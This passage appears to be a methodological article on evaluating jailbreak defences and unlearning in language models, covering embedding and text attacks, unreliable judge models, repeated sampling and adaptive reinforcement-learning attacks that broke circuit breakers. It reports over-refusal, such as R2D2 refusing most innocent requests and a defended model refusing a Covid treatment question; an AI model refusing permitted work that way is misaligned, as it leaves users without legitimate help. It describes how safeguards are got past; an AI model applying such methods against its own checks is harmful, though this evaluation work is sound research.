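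Scoring can still supply the answer. An evaluator who uses an answer key to pick the correct reply out of 100 adds up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. Schwinn and colleagues' best attack also took text from every layer, which gave it more attempts per question. Counting the correct replies, as in the comparison of 9.7% with 3.6%, avoids this problem.

### Attacks on refusal

Some attacks on refusal try to make a model produce an exact harmful string, as in half of AdvBench. When an embedding attack succeeds at this, it may show only that the vectors had enough capacity to encode the string.

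Most attacks on refusal aim only at an affirmative opening, so any correct and useful details after it must come from the model. The 100% success rate against circuit breakers came from an attack of this kind, and Chen and colleagues' control doesn't undermine it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* is less clear because its target was the start of a harmful answer. An evaluator can deal with this by judging only the text after the target.

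Developers of an unlearned model claim that it lacks certain information, whereas a model that refuses may well have the information and withhold it. A successful attack on refusal therefore needs to show only that an attacker can get something harmful they didn't already have, not that the model has the knowledge. An attacker who had to write the whole answer into the target first has gained nothing from the model. Chen and colleagues themselves consider embedding attacks useful for testing models against powerful attackers, and they warn that someone who knows part of an answer may be able to extract the rest.

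### Testing a model that lacks the knowledge

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that can't know the answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, did this with BERT. They optimised input vectors to make BERT fill in facts, such as a person's birthplace, and tested the vectors on facts they hadn't used in the optimisation. BERT answered 48.6% correctly, but the researchers also extracted some correct answers from copies of BERT with random weights.

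The vectors had picked up patterns from the training facts, such as that an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA. A simple statistical classifier trained only on those facts, without a language model, got 24.6% of the test right. An evaluator who attributes everything the attack extracts to BERT will therefore overestimate how much factual knowledge BERT contains.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a control for unlearning tests by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They then used 32 questions to optimise universal attacks on the models' hidden states, and tested the attacks on other questions. The attacks were surprisingly effective when the model chose among four listed options, but failed when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the answers without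 showing the model the alternatives.

If the filter had missed enough text to teach the models the subject, the attacks should have worked in both formats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. For example, always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. Such tricks may also explain some of the accuracy that Che and colleagues' universal attacks achieved on multiple-choice biology questions.

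Ghosal and colleagues developed a training method that stores what is specific to each source in its own set of neurons, which the developer can later switch off. They trained one model on web text and the Harry Potter books and, as a control, another of the same size on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter neurons switched off, the token attack GCG needed prompts of about the same length to extract passages from the first model as from the second. This is much better evidence of removal than a low success rate on the first model alone would have been.

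### Unseen questions

An evaluator can also score a universal attack on facts that the attacker did not use. Deeb and Roger ran a similar test with fine-tuning instead of vectors. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others that nobody could infer from those 628. When the model had learned the facts in pretraining, it recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

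By contrast, for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning, the model recovered less than 35% after two of the three unlearning methods. Benchmarks like TOFU also add their facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Even when an attack is tested on unseen questions, it needs to be compared with the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors improved considerably, although it had never read anything about them. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess.

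### Limiting what the attack can supply

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", the amount of information an attack could add. They are concerned that text attacks could add information too. Earlier researchers had used a 100-token prefix to get an unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of about 1,300 four-choice biology questions correctly. At 2 bits per answer, storing that many answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

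Even if the prefix has room for the answers, it can only contain them if the optimisation put them there. The attackers optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, so the targets couldn't have supplied the answers to the others. However, the attack also pulled the unlearned model's internal states towards those of the original model, which knew many of the answers, so some information may have entered the prefix that way.

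To show that a prefix can carry information from one model to another, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test answers, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. With this prefix, the ordinary version of the model improved from 39.9% to 53.8% on the whole test, but the prefix may only have made it better at the multiple-choice format. In another of their tests, a text attack reached 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they checked the model's written answers.

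Text attacks can carry far less information than embedding attacks. A 20-token suffix from the same vocabulary holds at most 299 bits, enough for about 46 random characters, while a single free vector has room for as many bits as 4,300 tokens. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to define memorisation. A text counts as memorised only if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. Llama 2, for instance, needed only two optimised tokens after a request for a famous quotation to produce a 16-word quotation. Texts published after a model's training did not pass the test, and the unlearning methods examined in the paper barely changed the results. The same definition would be useless for embedding attacks, because one vector can make a model reproduce more than a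 thousand tokens of text it has never seen.

Using fewer vectors lowers the budget, but even a single vector usually leaves it too large if the target contains the answer. A small perturbation radius doesn't guarantee a small budget. If each of 4,096 coordinates could take only two values, however close together, the vector could still store 4,096 bits. Only the bits the model can use matter, and an evaluator can measure how many there are by running the same attack, with the same limits, on random strings. If the attack can make the model output random strings as long as the answers, its success on the answers is not evidence about the model's knowledge.

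Weaker methods are also worth trying first. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the forgotten data remains in a model's representations, and finds that models that retain more are easier to attack. Sometimes no optimisation is needed. When Chen and colleagues used a chat format and reworded their questions by hand, the model trained to forget Harry Potter revealed everything it had supposedly unlearned.

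## Scoring the answers and the cost to ordinary use

An attack success rate also depends on how the evaluator decides which answers are harmful. One attack can produce thousands of answers, so software usually makes the decision, and it sometimes marks harmless answers as harmful (false positives) or harmful answers as harmless (false negatives). Even a correct success rate doesn't measure how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness to ordinary users, since a useless model that refused every request would resist every attack.

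### How an answer counts as harmful

The simplest method is keyword matching. The evaluator lists phrases that are common in refusals, such as "Sorry", and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. With the toy model that developers trained not to name a fruit, "Sorry for the wait: pear" would count as a refusal, and "Sure, sure, sure" would count as a success. Embedding attacks that overfit often produce text like the second answer, and models with circuit breakers may produce gibberish that contains no refusal phrase.

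Early safety evaluations relied on toxicity classifiers, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring. These classifiers detect offensive language, not whether a model complied with a harmful request. They may therefore rate polite instructions for a crime as harmless and flag nonsense that contains a few swear words.

Most evaluators now use a judge, a language model that scores the answer, usually with the request included in its input. HarmBench's judge is Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for this purpose. The StrongREJECT judge gives a score from 0 to 1, and evaluators typically count anything above 0.5 as harmful. A judge can correctly classify "Sure, sure, sure" as naming no fruit, but it may fail on text unlike its training data. Xhonneux and colleagues used HarmBench's judge for most of their attacks, but scored one attack by hand because some answers were too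 unlike human writing for the judge to score reliably.

Style can also mislead judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 language models judge which source of text was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. This is a problem when testing defences, because many train a model to apologise, and an attacked model may apologise and then comply. Combining several judges helped, but even the best combinations were still sensitive to apologetic wording.

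People handle strange text better, but they need a rule for borderline answers. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. An evaluator interested only in practical danger would count fewer successful attacks.

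### How often judges are wrong

When Schwinn and Geisler reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, they checked HarmBench's judge by hand. They found one false positive in 20 random answers. Of another 20 answers that the judge had marked harmless, three were harmful. They concluded that the judge was probably not inflating the success rate.

The check was small, and one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25% at 95% confidence. False positives and false negatives also don't cancel out, because Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as broken if any of its 20 answers was harmful. A single false positive is enough for a request to be counted as broken, while a false negative makes no difference if the judge catches another harmful answer to the same request. They checked the request behind the one false positive they found, and other answers to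 it were harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, for which Schwinn is the corresponding author, is much more pessimistic. The researchers ran five kinds of text attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT first picked out the answers it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. They agreed with StrongREJECT on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless answers, but its counts show the reverse.)

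The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. On average the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" didn't help much. Depending on the attack used on Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

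These figures cover only difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had filtered out most plain refusals, which are common and easy to score, before the labellers saw them. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 confusing answers, of which 50 are harmful. A judge that scores every refusal correctly and guesses on the rest would be right about 95% of the time, but about half of the answers it marked as harmful would be harmless. So a judge can agree with people on most answers and still be unreliable at identifying successful attacks.

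The reliability of a judge's positive verdicts also depends on how often the attack really works. If a judge catches 85% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 94% of its positive verdicts are correct when half of all answers are harmful, but only 15% are correct when 1% of answers are harmful. This may partly explain why Schwinn and Geisler found so few false positives with a strong attack. In the audit, false positives most affected the results for Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 small random changes to a request and keeps any answer that the judge flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

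The audit did not include embedding attacks or models with added defences. It predicts that the gibberish produced by models with circuit breakers will make judging harder still, so an evaluator who tests such a model should have people label a sample of its answers.

Some judges give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, repeatedly submitted the same answers to two versions of Llama Guard, a judge from Meta. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The cause was the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the verdicts never changed. At 1, one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 32%, compared with 86% at zero. The test set had only ten requests, so the exact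 numbers are uncertain. Setting the temperature to zero is easy and makes the verdicts repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

### What repeated tries do

Language models also choose their own words at random in normal use, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

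1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect on 100 HarmBench requests. The table shows their results for GCG. They also had two people check 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had marked harmful. The judge was correct for 59% of the answers from single-answer tests, and for 54% of those where it had flagged exactly one of many answers to a request. The table's last two columns correct for these errors.

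| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers | 1 answer, corrected | 50 answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 25% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 6% | 37% | 5% | 35% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer per request and less safe with 50. The correction makes little difference to the 50-answer results because most of the broken requests had several flagged answers. If each flag has a 54% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of three flagged answers is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that only 22% of flags were right, which would lower that chance to 53%. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on which human check one uses.

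Sampling also takes little computation. Generating 92 answers takes about as much as one step of GCG. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 12% of requests in one try, 31% within ten, 56% within 100 and 71% within 1,000, according to StrongREJECT. With circuit breakers, the rate rose from 1% in one try to 13% within 1,000.

If every request had a 12% chance of being broken on each try, the formula above would predict that ten tries break 72% of them, but Beyer and colleagues measured 31%. Requests differ, and a model may answer some of them often and others almost never. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the success rate over 20 tries from the average rate on one try, and has to generate the answers.

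The appropriate score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scores several answers to each attack and distinguishes the highest score, which shows the worst the model did, from measures of how far the attack disables the safeguards in general. The highest score is the relevant one for an open-weight model, because its users can try as often as they like. Someone who gets a single chance, for example through text planted in an email, needs an attack that works reliably. Monteuuis and colleagues designed their ten-in-a-row rule to measure this reliability. It would be misleading as a measure of safety, because an attack that works half the time would almost always fail it.

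### What 40 requests can show

The number of requests limits what a test can establish, however good the judge is. Suppose an attack fails on all n requests in a random sample. The highest true success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 40, p is 7.2%. If the attack worked on 7.2% of all such requests, a sample of 40 would still contain no successes one time in 20. A useful approximation for p is 3/n.

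Xhonneux and colleagues report 100% robustness for Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each failed on all 40 HarmBench requests tested. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.2% for each attack. That upper bound assumes a random sample, but they used the first 40 requests on the list. On the same model trained with CAT, GCG succeeded on two of the 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

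A 7.2% success rate could be serious if attackers can try repeatedly. In the worst case, where every try on every request has that chance of success, attackers would succeed on 78% of requests within 20 tries. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs to test 299 requests with no successes. HarmBench contains enough text requests for this, but running GCG on all of them takes a long time, which is why Xhonneux and colleagues stopped at 40.

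The bound applies only to the three attacks in the test, so "100% robust" means that those attacks failed on all 40 requests. In their appendix, Xhonneux and colleagues tried another attack, which puts 64 examples of affirmative answers before the request. It succeeded on seven of the 40 requests (17.5%) against the same Phi-3 model. An embedding attack with no distance limit also drove the loss on the target answer to zero on all their models.

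### Capability tests that leave out the chat template

Developers usually cite scores on standard benchmarks as evidence that a defended model is still useful. For instance, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and ARC has school science questions. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a flaw in how earlier work combined these scores with safety tests.

A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Safety tests used the template, but MMLU and ARC usually run without it, which can greatly change a model's behaviour. ARC also compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. A model that refuses nearly everything in a chat could therefore score well on safety with the template and on capability without it, although no user could have that safety and capability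 at the same time.

To test for this, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote HARMLESS, a set of 40 innocent requests, such as how to bake a chocolate cake, phrased in the same commanding style as HarmBench's. They used the chat template and counted refusals by hand. They also wrote POLITEHARMBENCH, which rephrases HarmBench's harmful requests politely. The table includes R2D2, the defence that trains against GCG.

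| Model | MMLU score, no template | MMLU questions refused with template (of 5,700) | HARMLESS: answered | POLITEHARMBENCH: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3 | 0 | 100% | 52.5% |
| with CAT | 56.7 | 217 | 99% | 0% |
| R2D2 | 61.7 | 308 | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 | 0 | 100% | 42.5% |
| with CAT | 50.7 | 20 | 100% | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 | 0 | 97.5% | 25% |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 20 | 65% | 10% |
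| with CAPO | 67.2 | 2 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| with CAT | 38.3 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| with CAPO | 37.5 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

R2D2 had a higher MMLU score than the undefended Zephyr, but refused 23 of the 40 innocent requests. *MixAT* found the same problem by running MMLU with and without the template. Adding the template lowered the undefended model's score only from 56.2 to 55.6, but lowered R2D2's from 56.1 to 47.8.

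The template explains only part of R2D2's behaviour, because R2D2 still refused just 5% of MMLU questions when the template was used. The wording of the request also mattered. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it likewise refused a dangerous request phrased as a command but answered it when phrased as a polite question. Benchmarks of harmful requests tend to use commands such as "Tell me" and "Give instructions", and R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse the style as well as the content. This may also be why it did reasonably well on MT-Bench, a conversation test that uses the chat template but words its requests differently.

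Overfitting of this kind makes a model less useful and less safe. GCG failed on all 40 requests against R2D2, but polite rewording with no optimisation succeeded 12.5% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because Xhonneux and colleagues noticed harmful answers that the judge had marked as safe. CAT and CAPO mostly did better than R2D2, although Phi-3-mini with CAT refused about a third of the harmless requests. Both test sets are small, and their creators were comparing R2D2 with their own methods, but *MixAT*'s MMLU results independently support the criticism.

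### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Two measurements of how much circuit breakers increase Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests seem to contradict each other. Zou and colleagues, who developed the defence, measured an increase from 2.2% to 6.2%. A few days after they released the models, outside researchers measured an increase from 4% to 38.5%.

The two groups used different requests. Zou and colleagues took 500 English requests labelled non-toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most such requests don't mention anything dangerous. The outside researchers used OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive, built to provoke mistaken refusals. Llama 3 started with a low refusal rate on these, in line with *OR-Bench* (2024), which found that the model refused far fewer of them than earlier Llama models had.

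Both results can be right if circuit breakers mainly affect requests that sound dangerous. If about 12% of the WildChat requests resembled those in OR-Bench and the defence did not affect the rest, the refusal rate on WildChat would rise by the four percentage points that Zou and colleagues measured. The outside researchers also tried 200 WildChat requests and found a similar rise, from 5.5% to 9%. In further experiments, the protected model refused to help a person with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law".

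The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 20% of the 200 WildChat requests but only 9% of the OR-Bench requests. Many of its WildChat refusals were unrelated to danger, such as refusals to write stories about copyrighted characters. The model that scored the WildChat answers also misclassified some ordinary replies as refusals, so small differences in WildChat refusal rates mean little.

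It may be reasonable for a model with circuit breakers to refuse requests that sound suspicious, since a user who asks how to install software "without illicit activities" can easily rephrase. But if circuit breakers make a model harder to attack by making it refuse more borderline requests, the developer could have got some of the same benefit by lowering the threshold for refusal. A fairer comparison holds the refusal rate fixed. Zou and colleagues did this when they tested probes as an alternative, setting them to match circuit breakers' 6.2% refusal rate on WildChat. The average success rate over five types of test, one without any attack, was 3.1% for circuit breakers and 6.8% for the better probe. Matching the rates on OR-Bench would have been a harder test.

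Counting refusals is difficult for the same reason as counting harmful answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* results use a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals, so gibberish would count as a helpful answer. Zou and colleagues avoided this by also checking perplexity, which is high for most gibberish. But their training data included the harmless requests in XSTest, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence about circuit breakers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained the models without XSTest. Llama 3 then answered a slightly smaller share of XSTest requests, while Mistral answered drastically fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

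Results for other defences vary just as much between tests, so a refusal rate is only comparable with others from the same test. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Llama 3 8B refused 16.5% of harmless requests with circuit breakers and 28.5% with latent adversarial training, while Llama 2 7B refused 17% with circuit breakers and 17.5% with CAT. But *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training answered only 20.8% of XSTest's requests, and concludes that the method lowers attack success partly by refusing too much. On WildChat, R2D2 refused 10.6% of requests, Mistral with circuit breakers refused 3.4%, and the ordinary Mistral refused 2%.

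### What an evaluation should report

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that bias and noise enter at every stage of a safety evaluation. Readers can allow for much of this if the evaluator reports, for both the original and the defended model:

- the judge, its threshold and temperature, and how often people disagreed with it on a sample of attacked answers
- the number of answers per request, with the success rate for one answer and for the worst of them
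- the number of requests, how the evaluator chose them, and a confidence interval
- capability scores with the same chat template as the safety tests
- refusal rates on everyday requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, in several phrasings and from data that the developer didn't train on, with gibberish counted as a refusal

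## Whether the defence also holds against text attacks

Most attackers can only send text, so a developer who has trained a model against embedding attacks still needs to know how it responds to text attacks. The direct way to find out is to run text attacks, but they are slow, and the next attacker may use one the developer didn't test. An evaluator might therefore hope to predict the results of text attacks from those of embedding attacks, which take seconds.

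### A correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues ran an embedding attack and GCG on several versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO, and compared the losses that the two attacks reached. The Pearson correlation between the losses was 0.99, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together. The p-value was 0.0075, so if the losses were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur less than 1% of the time. The researchers suggest using embedding attacks to reduce the computation needed for robustness evaluations.

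The paper's text doesn't give the number of models behind this result, but r and p together imply it. For n models, p comes from comparing

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

with Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. If r is 0.99, p is about 0.09 for three models, 0.01 for four and 0.001 for five. With exactly four models, the calculation reduces to p = 1 − |r|. A p-value of 0.0075 then means that r is 0.9925, which rounds to the reported 0.99. The paper also describes an experiment with seven versions of Gemma, but seven models would have given a p-value below 0.0001.

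Four models can suggest that the two losses rise together, but they are too few to show how closely. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation between 0.68 and almost 1. A single extreme model can also produce a high correlation. Suppose three models have embedding losses of 1, 2 and 3 and GCG losses of 2, 1 and 2. Adding a fourth model with a loss of 20 under both attacks raises the correlation from 0 to 0.99. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the training radius, the GCG loss ranged from nearly 0 to about 15, so one extreme version could have had this effect. All the versions also came from one small model and one training method, so the result doesn't show that researchers can use embedding attacks to compare different models or defences.

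### Thirty-three models and six text attacks

Beyer and colleagues collected much more data in their study of fast proxies. They attacked 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. The six text attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, a set of jailbreak templates written by people, a language model trained to generate GCG-like suffixes, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token with beam search. Together they produced 727 prompts per request for each model, which made more than 7 million attempts in total. A request counted as broken if any of its prompts led to an answer that two judge models both rated harmful.

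They then checked how well three low-compute tests predicted the share of broken requests: an embedding attack, prefilling, and making the request without any attack.

Embedding attack results had a good linear fit with text attack results, with a correlation of 0.87. The fit was poor for plain requests, because they succeeded less than 5% of the time on nearly every model except those that the text attacks broke almost completely. But plain requests ranked the models most accurately. Across model families, their rank correlation with the text attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Their Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.83. If there were no ties, plain requests ordered just over 91% of pairs correctly, compared with between 80% and 87% for the other tests.

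Plain requests ranked the models better than embedding attacks only when the researchers used at least 50 requests. With fewer, embedding attacks did better. If one model complies with 1% of harmful requests and another with 3%, then in a test of 20 requests the first has an 82% chance of complying with none and the second a 54% chance, so the test often can't distinguish them. With 300 requests, these chances fall to 5% and about 0.01%. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

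The pattern was similar for predicting which version of Llama 3 8B would be most robust, among versions trained with circuit breakers for 1 to 300 steps. A developer who has enough requests and only wants to choose among training checkpoints may therefore not need an embedding attack.

### From a ranking to a level of safety

A test can rank models perfectly without showing that any of them is safe. Suppose plain requests succeed 1%, 2% and 4% of the time against three models, while text attacks succeed 60%, 80% and 99% of the time. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but text attacks still succeed against the best model more than half of the time.

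A high linear correlation doesn't give the level either, because adding 50 percentage points to every text attack's success rate would leave r unchanged. To predict a level, the evaluator has to fit a line to models on which both kinds of attack have already been run, and then allow for error. With r = 0.87, the typical error is

√(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49

times the standard deviation of the text attacks' success rates. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the typical error is about 15 points. A predicted success rate of 30% would then be compatible with anything from about 1% to 59%, which is too wide a range for deciding whether to release a model.

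The prediction also covers only these six attacks, which Beyer and colleagues ran with recommended settings and one answer per prompt. Even a perfect prediction of their combined success rate would only be a lower bound on the success rate a better attacker could achieve.

### Predicting attacks that the evaluator has not seen

Che and colleagues tested whether a model's vulnerability to tampering attacks, which change its weights or internal vectors, predicts its vulnerability to text attacks. They ran six tampering attacks and five text attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology to varying degrees. Models on which embedding attacks recovered more knowledge also tended to be more vulnerable to the best text attack. The same was true of pruning (removing some of the weights), fine-tuning on harmless text and attacks on hidden states. Three underlying factors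 explained 89% of the variation in how much the 11 attacks recovered, so the attacks probably exploit related weaknesses.

The 65 models were not independent, however. Almost all were snapshots from eight training runs, eight from each, so the number of separate cases is closer to eight. Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

The UK AI Security Institute then ran a text attack and kept its details from the rest of the team, which better imitated an unknown attacker. The correlations with this attack's success were weaker. Che and colleagues list pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly correlated with it, but they do not list embedding attacks.

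The evidence is weaker still for refusal, which most embedding-trained defences try to strengthen. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no reliable correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of their five text attacks. They attribute this to the small number of models. The success of tampering attacks did correlate well with that of Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that spreads its attempts over several turns of conversation.

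They also looked for an attack that could give a cautious upper estimate of how much knowledge text attacks can recover. The better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's attack on 60. A model that withstood this fine-tuning would probably withstand text attacks too, but fine-tuning defeated the unlearning in every model that was still useful. An evaluator who relied on it would reject nearly every defence, including any that would be adequate for a hosted model.

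Adding tampering attacks to text attacks improved predictions of the worst result from text attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The best combinations usually included several types of attack, which suggests that embedding attacks are better used alongside text attacks than in place of them.

### When developers train on the proxy

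The success rates of embedding and text attacks can stop correlating once developers train against embedding attacks. In ordinary models, both kinds of attack succeed less often if the model refuses more firmly, so one rate helps predict the other. But training against embedding attacks can lower their success rate without making the model refuse more firmly in general.

In the toy model, adversarial training added 3.44 to the score of "Sorry" for every input, which also gave some protection against the distant token "blue". Suppose training instead added 3.44 only when the embedding lies within the training radius of 0.3. An embedding attack with that radius would give the same result for both versions, but the second would have no protection against "blue".

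Beyer and colleagues included some models trained with CAT or latent adversarial training, but too few to show whether the correlation holds among them. Results from *MixAT* suggest it may not. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B on 40 requests. TAP is a method similar to PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting at once. The last column counts a request as a success if any of seven tests succeeded.

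| Training | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | TAP | PAIR | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 25% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 47.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Latent adversarial training (released model) | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

CAT made the model safer than latent adversarial training did on plain requests and on human-written jailbreaks, but far less safe across all seven tests. The results on plain requests differ by only one request, so that column alone is weak evidence of a reversed ranking. But CAT's results clearly show that a model can have near-zero attack success rates on tests that take little compute and a very high rate on another test. This was true even of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with CAT, against which plain requests and human-written jailbreaks never succeeded but PAIR succeeded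 65% of the time.

CAT made Llama 3 more robust to GCG's suffixes but not to PAIR or TAP, which rewrite the request. An evaluator who tested only suffixes would have concluded that robustness to embedding attacks carried over to text attacks in general.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone simply puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They argue that existing methods make the model robust around its training examples, but that those examples cover too few of the ways people might phrase a request. Two of them, Günnemann and Schwinn, had also helped to develop CAT.

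Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training, which generates more varied examples and then applies embedding attacks to them. The examples come from a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods. Like MixAT, the method still uses embedding attacks, which take little compute, but changes their starting points.

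Embedding attacks are also hard to use as a test of a model trained this way. If the evaluator uses the training radius, the test repeats what the developer optimised. With no limit on the radius, the attack breaks nearly every model, so the evaluator can't use the results to rank them. An intermediate radius might work, but someone would first have to show that results at that radius predict how well text attacks work on other models trained with the same method.

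### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the text attacks described so far in this section were ready-made. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

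Circuit breakers were among the 12. The attack on them used reinforcement learning to train a language model, which had no safety training, to write prompts. The attacking model sent a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each request, and training then adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests tested, and the researchers checked the successful attempts by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

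The embedding attack on circuit breakers had also reached 100%, so in this case the embedding result was a correct sign of a weakness to text attacks. GCG understated that weakness, succeeding on only 23% of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers even with a judge's score as its objective. Reinforcement learning probably did better partly because it can produce whole paragraphs of ordinary language, while GCG edits a short suffix.

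The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of it. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that circuit breakers make some attacks less successful. A developer may still value a defence that stops casual attackers, but can't describe it as robust.

*The Attacker Moves Second* considers gradient methods still unreliable for text, because the set of possible prompts is huge, a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and the methods are slow and hard to tune. It generally recommends attacks that work on the words directly. Its reasons are plausible, but its experiments barely test them. The researchers used a gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. Against RPO, the gradient attack, GCG, succeeded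 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%.

They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, and that meaningful robustness has come only from optimising attacks inside the training loop. Even then, they say, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training. The evidence they cite for this comes from image classifiers. They loosely class circuit breakers as a defence that trains on existing attacks, although the method uses no attacks.

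CAT and latent adversarial training, neither of which was among the 12 defences, optimise their attacks during training. On this argument, they should offer real protection against small changes to the embeddings or hidden states. Any protection against text attacks would be an additional benefit that the developer has to demonstrate separately. *MixAT*'s results for CAT fit this view.

### Human attackers and longer conversations

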